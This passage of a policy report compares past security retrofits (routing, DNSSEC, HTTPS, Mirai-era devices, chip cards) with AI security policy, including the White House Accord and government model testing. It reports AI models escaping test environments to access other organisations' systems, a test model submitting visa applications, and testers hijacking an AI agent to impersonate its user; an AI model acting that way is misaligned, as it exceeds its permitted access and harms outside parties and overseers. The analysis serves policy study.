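After 2020, progress mostly stopped. Thompson and colleagues found that many of the remaining sites could have switched fairly easily, but their operators had never given it any attention. Some sites used an unencrypted address only to forward visitors to an encrypted one, so users never saw the warning label. In October 2026 Chrome began asking users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the old label appeared only after the user's data had been exposed. But a stronger warning would have made the web unpleasant to use while unencrypted sites were common.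 By 2025 a stronger warning was tolerable, and the median user in a trial saw fewer than one a week. Google could be strict with the last few percent of sites because most had already switched.

The same control lets browser makers replace encryption that is becoming outdated. On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys based on P-256, a widely used type of cryptography. Affected sites have a little over three months to get new certificates, or their visitors will see a full-page warning. Nobody could set such a deadline for DNSSEC, though it is too early to know how smoothly Chrome's change will go.

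### Connected devices

Makers of cheap internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers often shipped every unit with the same password and no automatic updates. The danger was public well before the best-known attack on them. In 2012 an anonymous researcher took control of about 420,000 such devices, most of them through default or missing passwords, and used them to survey the internet.

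Malicious software called Mirai did the same for criminal purposes in 2016. It searched the internet for devices and tried about 60 common username and password combinations on them. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices. On 21 October 2016 attackers used it to flood Dyn, a company that answered domain name lookups for many large websites, with traffic, and users across the United States and Europe lost access to Twitter, Netflix and other services.

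The owner of an infected camera might not notice, because the camera still worked, and the manufacturer had already made the sale. Neither had much reason to spend money protecting Dyn. A more careful manufacturer would have had to charge more than its competitors for a benefit that buyers couldn't see.

Britain began with a voluntary code of practice for internet-connected consumer products, published in October 2018. Annual surveys by the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that the share of manufacturers with a public way to report security flaws rose from about 10% in 2018 to 27% in 2022. This was slow progress, since a working contact address is about the cheapest measure in the code. Parliament passed a law in 2022 that took effect on 29 April 2024. It bans default passwords that are the same across a product line, and requires manufacturers to provide a contact for reporting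 flaws and to say how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers most products with digital components, including software. It entered into force in December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from December 2027, eleven years after Mirai.

Both laws mostly apply to products not yet sold. They do little about a camera installed in 2015 whose manufacturer has since closed. The practical fix for such a device is to replace it, but an owner who doesn't know it is infected has no reason to do so.

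### Payment cards

A magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip can produce a different code for each transaction, so a copied code is useless for the next one. French banks had put chips in all their cards by the end of 1992, and the international chip standard dates from the mid-1990s, but American shops were still swiping stripes twenty years later.

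The card networks changed this by moving the cost of fraud. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit in an American shop. From that month, the loss fell on the shop's side if the genuine card had a chip and the shop had no chip reader. Visa counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 3.7 million in mid-2019, or 80% of storefronts. It also reported that counterfeit losses at merchants who had started accepting chip cards were 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015.

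As more shops installed chip readers, counterfeiters had fewer places to use fake cards. Shops that delayed became better targets, which increased the pressure on them to install readers too. Petrol stations got extensions until April 2021 because replacing the electronics inside pumps was slow and expensive. Much of the fraud moved to online purchases, where a chip makes no difference.

The major card networks introduced PCI, the payment card industry's data security standard, in December 2004 for businesses that store or handle card data. They enforce it through the contracts businesses need to accept cards. The standard covers measures such as encryption, access controls and regular testing. Comiter names PCI as a model for his proposed AI security compliance programme, which appropriate regulators would enforce in each industry.

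PCI's record is less encouraging than that of the liability shift. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that 55% of the organisations it examined in 2016 were still fully compliant when assessors checked them between certifications. By 2019 the share had fallen to 28%. The American retailer Target was certified in September 2013, a few weeks before thieves began stealing about 40 million card numbers from its systems. A company can therefore pass an audit without being secure for the rest of the year. PCI may still have prevented many thefts, since nobody knows what retailers would have done without it.

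### What made the difference

The table compares the five cases. For payment cards, it covers only the American move to chips, because PCI compliance has no comparable measure of adoption.

| Technology | Who had to act | Did early adopters gain? | Who could force change? | Deadline or liability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet routing | About 74,000 networks | A little, and more as large carriers began checking | Large carriers and some national registries | None for most networks | 14% of IPv4 routes valid in 2019, 60% in February 2026 |
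| Domain names | Name owners, registries and internet providers | Very little | Registries, for part of the work | None for most owners | 9.4% of popular names signed in 2024 |
| Web encryption | Website owners | Yes, at once | Browser makers | Browser warnings from 2017 | 30–45% of Chrome page loads in 2015, 95–99% around 2020 |
| Connected devices | Manufacturers, and owners of old devices | No, they had higher costs | Governments of large markets | UK law from 2024, most EU duties from 2027 | 10% of makers had a way to report flaws in 2018, 27% in 2022 |
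| Chip cards in the US | Banks and millions of merchants | Yes, after liability moved | Card networks | Liability from October 2015 | 80% of storefronts by mid-2019 |

The number of parties doesn't explain much by itself, since millions of website owners and merchants changed faster than 74,000 networks. Web encryption and chip cards had two advantages over the slower retrofits. Each website owner or merchant gained by switching, and a few companies could penalise those who didn't. Threats from Visa or Chrome were credible because shops need to accept cards and websites need visitors.

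Making the change easier and less expensive also mattered, though its effect is harder to isolate. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and removed most of the labour. DNSSEC's defenders hope automation will make it similarly easy to deploy, but easier signing won't persuade an internet provider to check signatures if the provider sees no benefit. Routing security falls between these two cases. Its adoption rose quickly once large carriers began discarding invalid routes, because a signed record then protected whoever published it.

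The US government's main tool was milder. In June 2024 the Federal Communications Commission proposed making broadband providers report on their routing security (*Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing*). Reporting might have helped with simple neglect, which was common in both routing and web encryption, but it wouldn't have changed who pays for the routers.

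### Do these cases support acting early?

These cases support a weaker claim than Comiter's. All five retrofits came late, and people suffered attacks in the meantime that an early fix would probably have prevented. But two went quickly once the incentives changed, so late action can sometimes work. DNSSEC had a published standard in 1997, when the web was small, but the early start did not help because the design was hard to operate and few people had a reason to use it.

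None of these histories provides the ratio of late to early costs used in the cost model, because nobody built a secure version of the same technology for comparison. The routers of 1989 might have been too slow to run a version of BGP that signed every announcement, and operators might have chosen a simpler, less secure protocol instead.

The sample is also biased, since these cases are well known largely because something went wrong. Technologies whose designers got security right attract less attention, as do products that failed because security made them too expensive or awkward to use. Including such cases could strengthen or weaken the argument for early action.

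Mobile phone designers did act fairly early, and this improved security, but they still had to fix a flaw later. Criminals cloned the first analogue phones by picking up their identification numbers over the radio. GSM, the digital system that went into service in 1991, made this much harder by using encryption and a secret key in each SIM card. But GSM required only the phone to prove its identity, not the network, so attackers could set up fake phone masts. Later systems corrected this mistake, although many phones continued to accept GSM connections for decades.

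### Where AI is similar and where it isn't

A hosted AI model looks most like the web, because the few leading developers can update their models centrally and could impose conditions on customers, as Chrome does on websites. For instance, a developer could refuse to let its model make payments unless the customer's software requires a person to approve them. Customers who disliked the rule might switch to a competitor, so the developers would probably have to act together or have some legal backing.

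But Chrome's developers were asking websites to install encryption that worked, and nobody has a comparable remedy for prompt injection. Routing security is also an easier problem, because a router only has to check whether a signed record permits an announcement, while a model reading an email has to judge what the text means. These histories show how long people take to adopt a known fix. For some AI attacks, finding a fix will take additional time. Restrictions outside the model, such as payment caps and narrow permissions, are more like the older fixes, and an industry could spread them in similar ways.

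Businesses that use AI agents are in a similar position to the merchants in 2015, but the merchants could see what fraud cost them. Banks record disputed payments and can usually tell which shop accepted the counterfeit card. A company whose agent has been misled may never find out. If it does, the developer, the software supplier and the company may each blame the others. Moving liability works best when someone can establish what happened, so AI would need better records first. Sharing information about attacks has the same problem as DNSSEC, because a company that reports the text that fooled its agent mostly helps other companies.

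Protecting model weights fits none of the five cases well. A developer owns the weights and has a commercial reason to guard them, which puts it in a better position than a camera maker. But it cannot cancel stolen weights the way banks could cancel and replace the card numbers stolen from Target.

AI also changes faster than these earlier technologies did. Web encryption took about five years to spread after free certificates arrived, and it was the fastest retrofit on the internet itself. ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. An AI safeguard that spread as quickly as web encryption could easily reach most users after the systems it was meant for had gone out of use.

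Open-weight models are closest to the cameras that Mirai infected, because the developer can't make anyone install an update. They are harder to deal with in one way, because a camera eventually breaks, while people can copy a model file indefinitely. An honest business that runs such a model can still restrict what it can do or replace it with a newer version, but someone who downloaded it to attack others will do neither. A law like Britain's could change what developers release in future, but it wouldn't affect copies that attackers already have.

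## Choosing between voluntary agreement, shared funding and legal duty

Web encryption and chip cards spread quickly once website owners and merchants gained by switching. But many AI security measures cost a company more than it gets back, even when they would save the public a great deal. A government can ask companies to adopt these measures anyway, help pay for them, or require them by law.

### Why firms turn down worthwhile security

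Suppose a new system for detecting intruders would cost a developer $30 million and save it $20 million in expected losses. The system would also save other people $60 million, because thieves who stole the developer's model would use it to attack hospitals and banks. (These numbers are again invented.) Society as a whole would gain $50 million, but the developer declines because it would lose $10 million.

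A subsidy of more than $10 million would persuade the developer to buy the system. With $15 million, the developer comes out $5 million ahead, and the public still gains $45 million after paying for the subsidy. But officials know less about the developer's costs than the developer does, and a company that was going to buy the system anyway has good reason to ask for the money.

The government could instead buy only from developers that have the system. If the system costs $10 million, a developer gains $2 million by adopting it to win a contract that brings $12 million in profit, but would give up a contract that brings only $8 million. The condition also has no effect on companies that don't sell to the government.

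Liability makes the developer pay for harm to others, and it can work even if victims recover only part of their losses. The developer will buy the system if it expects to pay more than $10 million of the $60 million, or one-sixth. But victims have to prove that the attackers used that developer's model. And a startup with $5 million can't pay more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit isn't enough to make it buy the system.

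A legal mandate depends on enforcement. If the fine is $40 million and inspectors catch one violator in five, the expected fine is $8 million, so breaking the law is still cheaper than obeying it. If they catch half, the expected fine is $20 million and the developer complies. A mandate can also apply to companies where the measure costs more than it saves. If a smaller developer's model is much less dangerous, the public might save only $5 million. Society would then spend $30 million to save $25 million, including the developer's own savings.

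| Policy | Developer's gain from buying the system, compared with declining |
|---|---|
| None | –$10 million |
| Subsidy of $15 million | +$5 million |
| Condition on a contract worth $12 million in profit | +$2 million |
| Liability for a quarter of the public's losses | +$5 million |
| Mandate with a $40 million fine and a 50% chance of getting caught | +$10 million |

### What a rival's refusal does to a pact

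A voluntary pact without subsidies or fines has to rely on what companies gain from one another's security. Suppose two developers are each considering buying the same security system, and $15 million of the $60 million benefit from each purchase goes to the other developer, because a theft at one company makes customers trust both less. If both buy it, each loses $10 million on its own system but gains $15 million from the other's, leaving each $5 million better off.

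But each would do even better by letting the other pay. A developer that refuses while its rival complies gains $15 million and spends nothing, while the rival loses $10 million. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, so both may refuse and gain nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the developer that refuses also cuts its prices and takes $10 million of business from its rival, the rival's loss doubles to $20 million.

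A voluntary pact can survive if a company would lose more by refusing to comply than it would save. Customers might leave, or the other members might stop complying too, which is a real threat among companies that expect to deal with one another for years. These penalties work only if outsiders can tell who has complied, which is hard because much of a company's security is secret.

Anthropic has noted that it can lower its own required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them (Mengesha, 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*). This keeps Anthropic from bearing the burden of safeguards alone, but one careless developer can then lead others to weaken their protections.

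### Agreeing on responses in advance

Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies focus on preventing harm, for instance by testing models and withholding dangerous ones, and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. He blames the incentives in the example above, where whoever invests in preparedness pays for it but the benefits are spread widely.

Mengesha adds that uncertainty makes cooperation harder. In experiments on climate change, players could contribute money to avoid a catastrophe that would occur beyond some threshold. When they didn't know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted everyone to cooperate. Mengesha thinks this happened because each player became less confident that the others would contribute. He expects the same problem among AI developers because they disagree about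 how much risk is acceptable and don't know what their rivals would do in a crisis.

His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of possible emergencies, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans. Suppose a developer expects cloud providers to immediately close any account running a stolen model, but the largest provider plans to wait for a court order. The authority would find the mismatch before a theft happened.

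Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. They might also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act as promised. The registry is only a proposal. A company might file a convincing plan that it could not carry out, so Mengesha suggests testing the plans with drills. He accepts that the registry couldn't guarantee cooperation, but thinks it could still work better than having companies work out their responses separately.

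Other fields offer precedents. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within fixed times, and nuclear regulators use a common scale to classify accidents. But Mengesha points out that these arrangements developed over decades, and that AI incidents are harder to classify.

### Five kinds of partnership

Gekker and colleagues distinguish five kinds of partnership between governments and companies: infrastructure, knowledge, research, regulatory and financial. Each can change a different factor in the developer's decision.

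A financial partnership has the most direct effect, because the government pays some of the $30 million. An infrastructure partnership might reduce the cost by letting several developers share a guarded site. A research partnership might find a cheaper way to do the same job, though probably not in time for the current decision.

A knowledge partnership can change how much the developer expects to gain from buying the system. Suppose an intelligence agency shows the developer that a foreign government is already trying to steal its model. The developer might then decide that the system would save it $35 million instead of $20 million, and buy it without a subsidy. Sharing this information costs the government little, but it works only if the developer was underestimating its own risk. If the threat is mainly to the public, better information won't persuade the developer to buy the system.

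In a regulatory partnership, officials and companies might develop requirements together, which would help the government avoid demanding a safeguard that doesn't work. If the requirements become compulsory, they also protect a careful developer from a rival that would otherwise refuse to meet them.

Gekker and colleagues developed their agenda by interviewing more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, then refining the results at a workshop. Participants scored possible projects for importance and cost-effectiveness, and specialists wrote up the highest-scoring ones. Partnerships ranked sixth for importance.

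| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI | Open collection of trusted AI security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for the most demanding simulated attacks on AI systems |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access and do | Plans for responding to incidents |
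| 4 | Hardware that protects model weights and data while in use | Risk management framework for AI agents |
| 5 | Research on getting AI to write more secure code | Studying how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships for AI security | Sharing information about threats and incidents |

Information sharing is the only project in the top six for both importance and cost-effectiveness. A deterrence strategy ranked first for importance but isn't among the six most cost-effective, perhaps because it would need years of work across a government.

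Some of the people who produced the agenda could profit from it. Three work for Irregular, the security-testing company, whose researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. The second and fourth most cost-effective projects resemble what these companies sell. The research organisation RAND, where several other authors work, asked independent reviewers to check the method and recommendations for bias.

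The top item on each list would bring the two companies little obvious business, which is somewhat reassuring. The small sample is a bigger problem, because with about 20 people the difference between third and sixth place may not mean much.

### A joint project among allies

The largest partnership proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is a project led by the United States and its allies to train frontier models. Training would move to shared facilities with extensive security controls, and participants would get access to the advanced chips they need for it. Belfield argues that this could be more secure and more legitimate than separate efforts by large companies or individual countries.

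The governments would begin with a pilot and increase investment if it went well. They would then bring in the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. If the plan succeeded, it would largely remove the prisoner's dilemma among the allies' developers, because there would no longer be rival developers deciding whether to pay for security.

Belfield assumed that training would soon cost so much that only the richest companies and states could afford it. He estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 might need a 5-gigawatt data centre, which would use as much power as the largest nuclear plants supply, and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. So far private investors have been willing to pay. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation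 of roughly $1.4 trillion. A company that can raise such sums has little financial reason to give up control of its models.

The pilot would be a sensible way to test the idea, but absorbing every other project would be hard to reverse. It would also create the kind of large, expensive project whose mistakes, Collingridge found, are hard to correct. A thief who broke into the shared facilities might also find everyone's best models in one place.

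### The White House Accord

The US government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed White House commitments in 2023, are not on this list.

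The accord has four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to ensure that models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
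4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The part about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got out of a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and after OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second and fourth layers could make such warnings harder to dismiss, because they give internal critics a route to the board. None of the layers specifically covers theft of model weights, although the 2023 commitments did.

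The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that it mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it. Companies also appeared free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Avani Desai, who heads Schellman, alleges in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Schellman sells AI audits, so Desai has a commercial interest in how the accord develops.

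Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That would be stronger than the accord they signed, because a company has a reason to look for failures at its rivals. Under the accord, each company instead hires an auditor to examine itself.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials met the six companies and announced some, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The six include SpaceX, which now owns xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

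Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every date by hiring an auditor and holding a meeting, before anyone knew whether its controls worked. The dates do make it easier to notice a company that does nothing.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials at that meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

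The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of and accountability for models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches and other problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a working group on the accord.

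*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to a State Department spokesman, a test model at Anthropic had submitted visa applications. In response, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to fix problems. But a White House account of the first official meeting indicated that members did not discuss new laws or rules, so it was unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

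In November the Justice Department created its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to serve as its main link to the Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Prosecutors can enforce existing laws against hacking or fraud, but they can't prosecute a company merely for breaking a voluntary promise to hire an auditor.

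Critics have questioned whether the task force has the right people. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted the absence of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American infrastructure operators defend themselves. Part of the task force's job is to work with those operators, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that it could struggle to do so without CISA.

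The point about expertise is only partly fair. None of the four leaders made a career in computer security, but Cairncross's office coordinates national cyber policy, and the science advisers can consult specialists. The absence of CISA is harder to make up for, because water and power companies already deal with that agency. In November the task force discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the law supporting this kind of information sharing was due to expire the following month. Operators would then have less legal protection just as a new group of officials asked them for more information.

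### Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

The 2023 White House commitments are the closest test of the accord. Sixteen companies eventually signed them, promising among other things to test their models, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises.

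The 16 companies scored 52% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, so the 11 companies that scored zero may have had undisclosed protection for their weights, even excellent protection. Developers have a good reason not to publish details that would help a thief, but they could tell the public that an independent assessor had checked their defences without describing how the defences work. If they disclose nothing, customers and rivals can't distinguish a company that kept its promise from one that ignored it, and a pact that depends on reputation has little effect.

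The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but the programme had no explicit penalties for breaking them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, and found that members improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join.

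One explanation is that heavy polluters joined to improve their reputations and then relied on other members' efforts. King and Lenox could not assign companies to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. The programme might also have encouraged non-members to improve. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later found an even less favourable result: plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members. The industry's trade association eventually required outside certification.

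Self-regulation has worked better in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect every member's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the institute's president compared plants' ratings in front of the assembled chief executives, which put peer pressure on poor performers. When one utility failed to improve its Peach Bottom plant, the institute complained to the utility's board, and the company's top executives left. Operators had a strong reason to cooperate, because another serious accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. They also knew that a government regulator could shut down a plant, as it had at Peach Bottom.

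The White House Accord also covers a few large companies, and a disaster at one would hurt the others. But it has no common inspectorate, and no regulator is ready to step in if the companies fail. For now, it looks more like early Responsible Care. The external audits could move it closer to the nuclear model if the companies use a common standard and share the results with one another.

### The case for voluntary agreements

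Supporters can point to the accord's speed. The White House announced the first deadlines 65 days after the signing, and all of them fall within two months of that announcement. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gave companies three years from when it became law until most duties applied.

Developers also know more than legislators about how their models fail. If a voluntary standard proves useless, companies can replace it at their next meeting, whereas a legislature might take years to amend a law. This speed matters because attackers can get past a promising filter within months. But companies can abandon a useful standard just as easily, particularly if it is expensive.

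An agreement can also lead to a law. The accord acknowledges that governments may eventually turn its measures into "laws or regulations". Britain made parts of its voluntary code for connected devices compulsory after most manufacturers had failed to adopt even a simple measure.

The signatories and their supporters disagree about whether the accord is such a first step. Amodei called it "a start" and proposed legislation in November. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and later dismissed Amodei's proposal as regulatory capture. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interpreted the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Delays in carrying out the accord could postpone stronger protection if the government treats it as a replacement for law.

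Informal agreements can also leave people out. In August, the government agreed a separate voluntary framework for testing models but kept the text private, and smaller developers were unhappy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. A startup can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the largest companies wrote it to suit themselves.

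Voluntary agreements are therefore most useful where companies already have some reason to cooperate and others can check what they do. They are a poor way to get a company to spend $30 million for a $20 million benefit. The table shows which kind of problem each form of cooperation suits.

| Form | Problem it suits | Possible use in AI security | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | A few companies gain from cooperating, and the best methods are still changing | Developing common audit methods and sharing lessons from incidents | A member can save money by quietly not complying |
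| Shared funding | The public gets most of the benefit, and the company can't justify the full cost | Protecting model weights from foreign intelligence services | Companies may take money for things they would have done anyway |
| Purchase condition | The government is an important customer | Requiring strict limits on agents sold to public agencies | It doesn't affect companies that sell elsewhere |
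| Liability | Victims can trace the harm, and the responsible company can pay | Unauthorised payments by a company's AI agent | Many attacks are hard to trace, and small companies may go bankrupt |
| Legal duty | Failure could seriously harm the public, and inspectors can check compliance | Reporting serious incidents and meeting a minimum level of protection | A bad rule applies to everyone, and a good one needs enforcement |

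## Testing models with government before release

Under the voluntary White House Accord, each company hires an auditor to check its controls. Government scientists also test the models, sometimes before public release, under a separate voluntary arrangement that began two years before the Accord.

The Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. The institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. Since this autumn, it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

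On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had reported more than 40 evaluations. The announcement of the agreements disappeared from the government's website within a week, and Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

### How a joint test works

The May agreements cover testing before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may give CAISI versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed.

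Testers want versions without safeguards because a public model refuses many dangerous requests. If it doesn't carry out an attack, they can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards stopped it. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do, which is also roughly what someone who stole the weights would get. Testers also need the public version, to find out how hard its safeguards are to get around.

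Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published detailed results from its tests of AI models' hacking abilities. In April it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations because its hacking abilities were potentially dangerous. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of test. In the first, called capture the flag, the model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a computer system. Before April 2025 no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of them.

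The second kind is closer to a real attack. In a simulation called The Last Ones, the model has to complete a 32-step takeover of a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI later tested a version of Mythos Preview from a later point in its development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. The Last Ones result is weak evidence for this, because if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would differ by three or more out of ten about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing, because the earlier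 version had stalled before reaching the later stages.

These simulations were easier than many real attacks. The Decoder reports AISI's caveats that the networks had no defenders or security software and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI could therefore say that the model was able to attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but not whether it could get into a well-defended one.

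CAISI has also worked on chemistry with the testing company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful substance or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right; the best got about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. A developer could use the results on refusals to retrain a model, though Scale has not reported that anyone has.

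When testers find a weakness, they can report it to the developer privately and test again after the fix. In September 2025 OpenAI described this process with ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined two software flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and got past its protections about half the time. They could then control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

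That was an easy case because OpenAI wanted to fix the problem and could do so with little effort. CAISI is not a regulator and cannot itself stop a release if a developer disagrees with its findings.

### The executive order of 2 June

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave other agencies the leading role. Its text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models". The order doesn't mention CAISI, though the agencies have to consult its parent institute. (A separate part of the order sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.)

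The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help infrastructure operators strengthen their defences before everyone else has the model.

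Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked that draft. PBS suggests that a longer wait might have looked too burdensome for a fast-moving industry, and quotes Trump as saying he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China.

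A shorter wait burdens developers less, but AISI's experience with Mythos Preview suggests a problem with a fixed wait of any length. If the developer keeps training the model after handing it over, it may release a more capable version than the government tested. The agencies could deal with this by also testing the final version.

The order covers only hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous in chemistry but poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. That clause limits what agencies can do under the order, but not under other laws.

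### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June the US government used export controls to ban all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful model, Fable 5, and the related Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Android Authority explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

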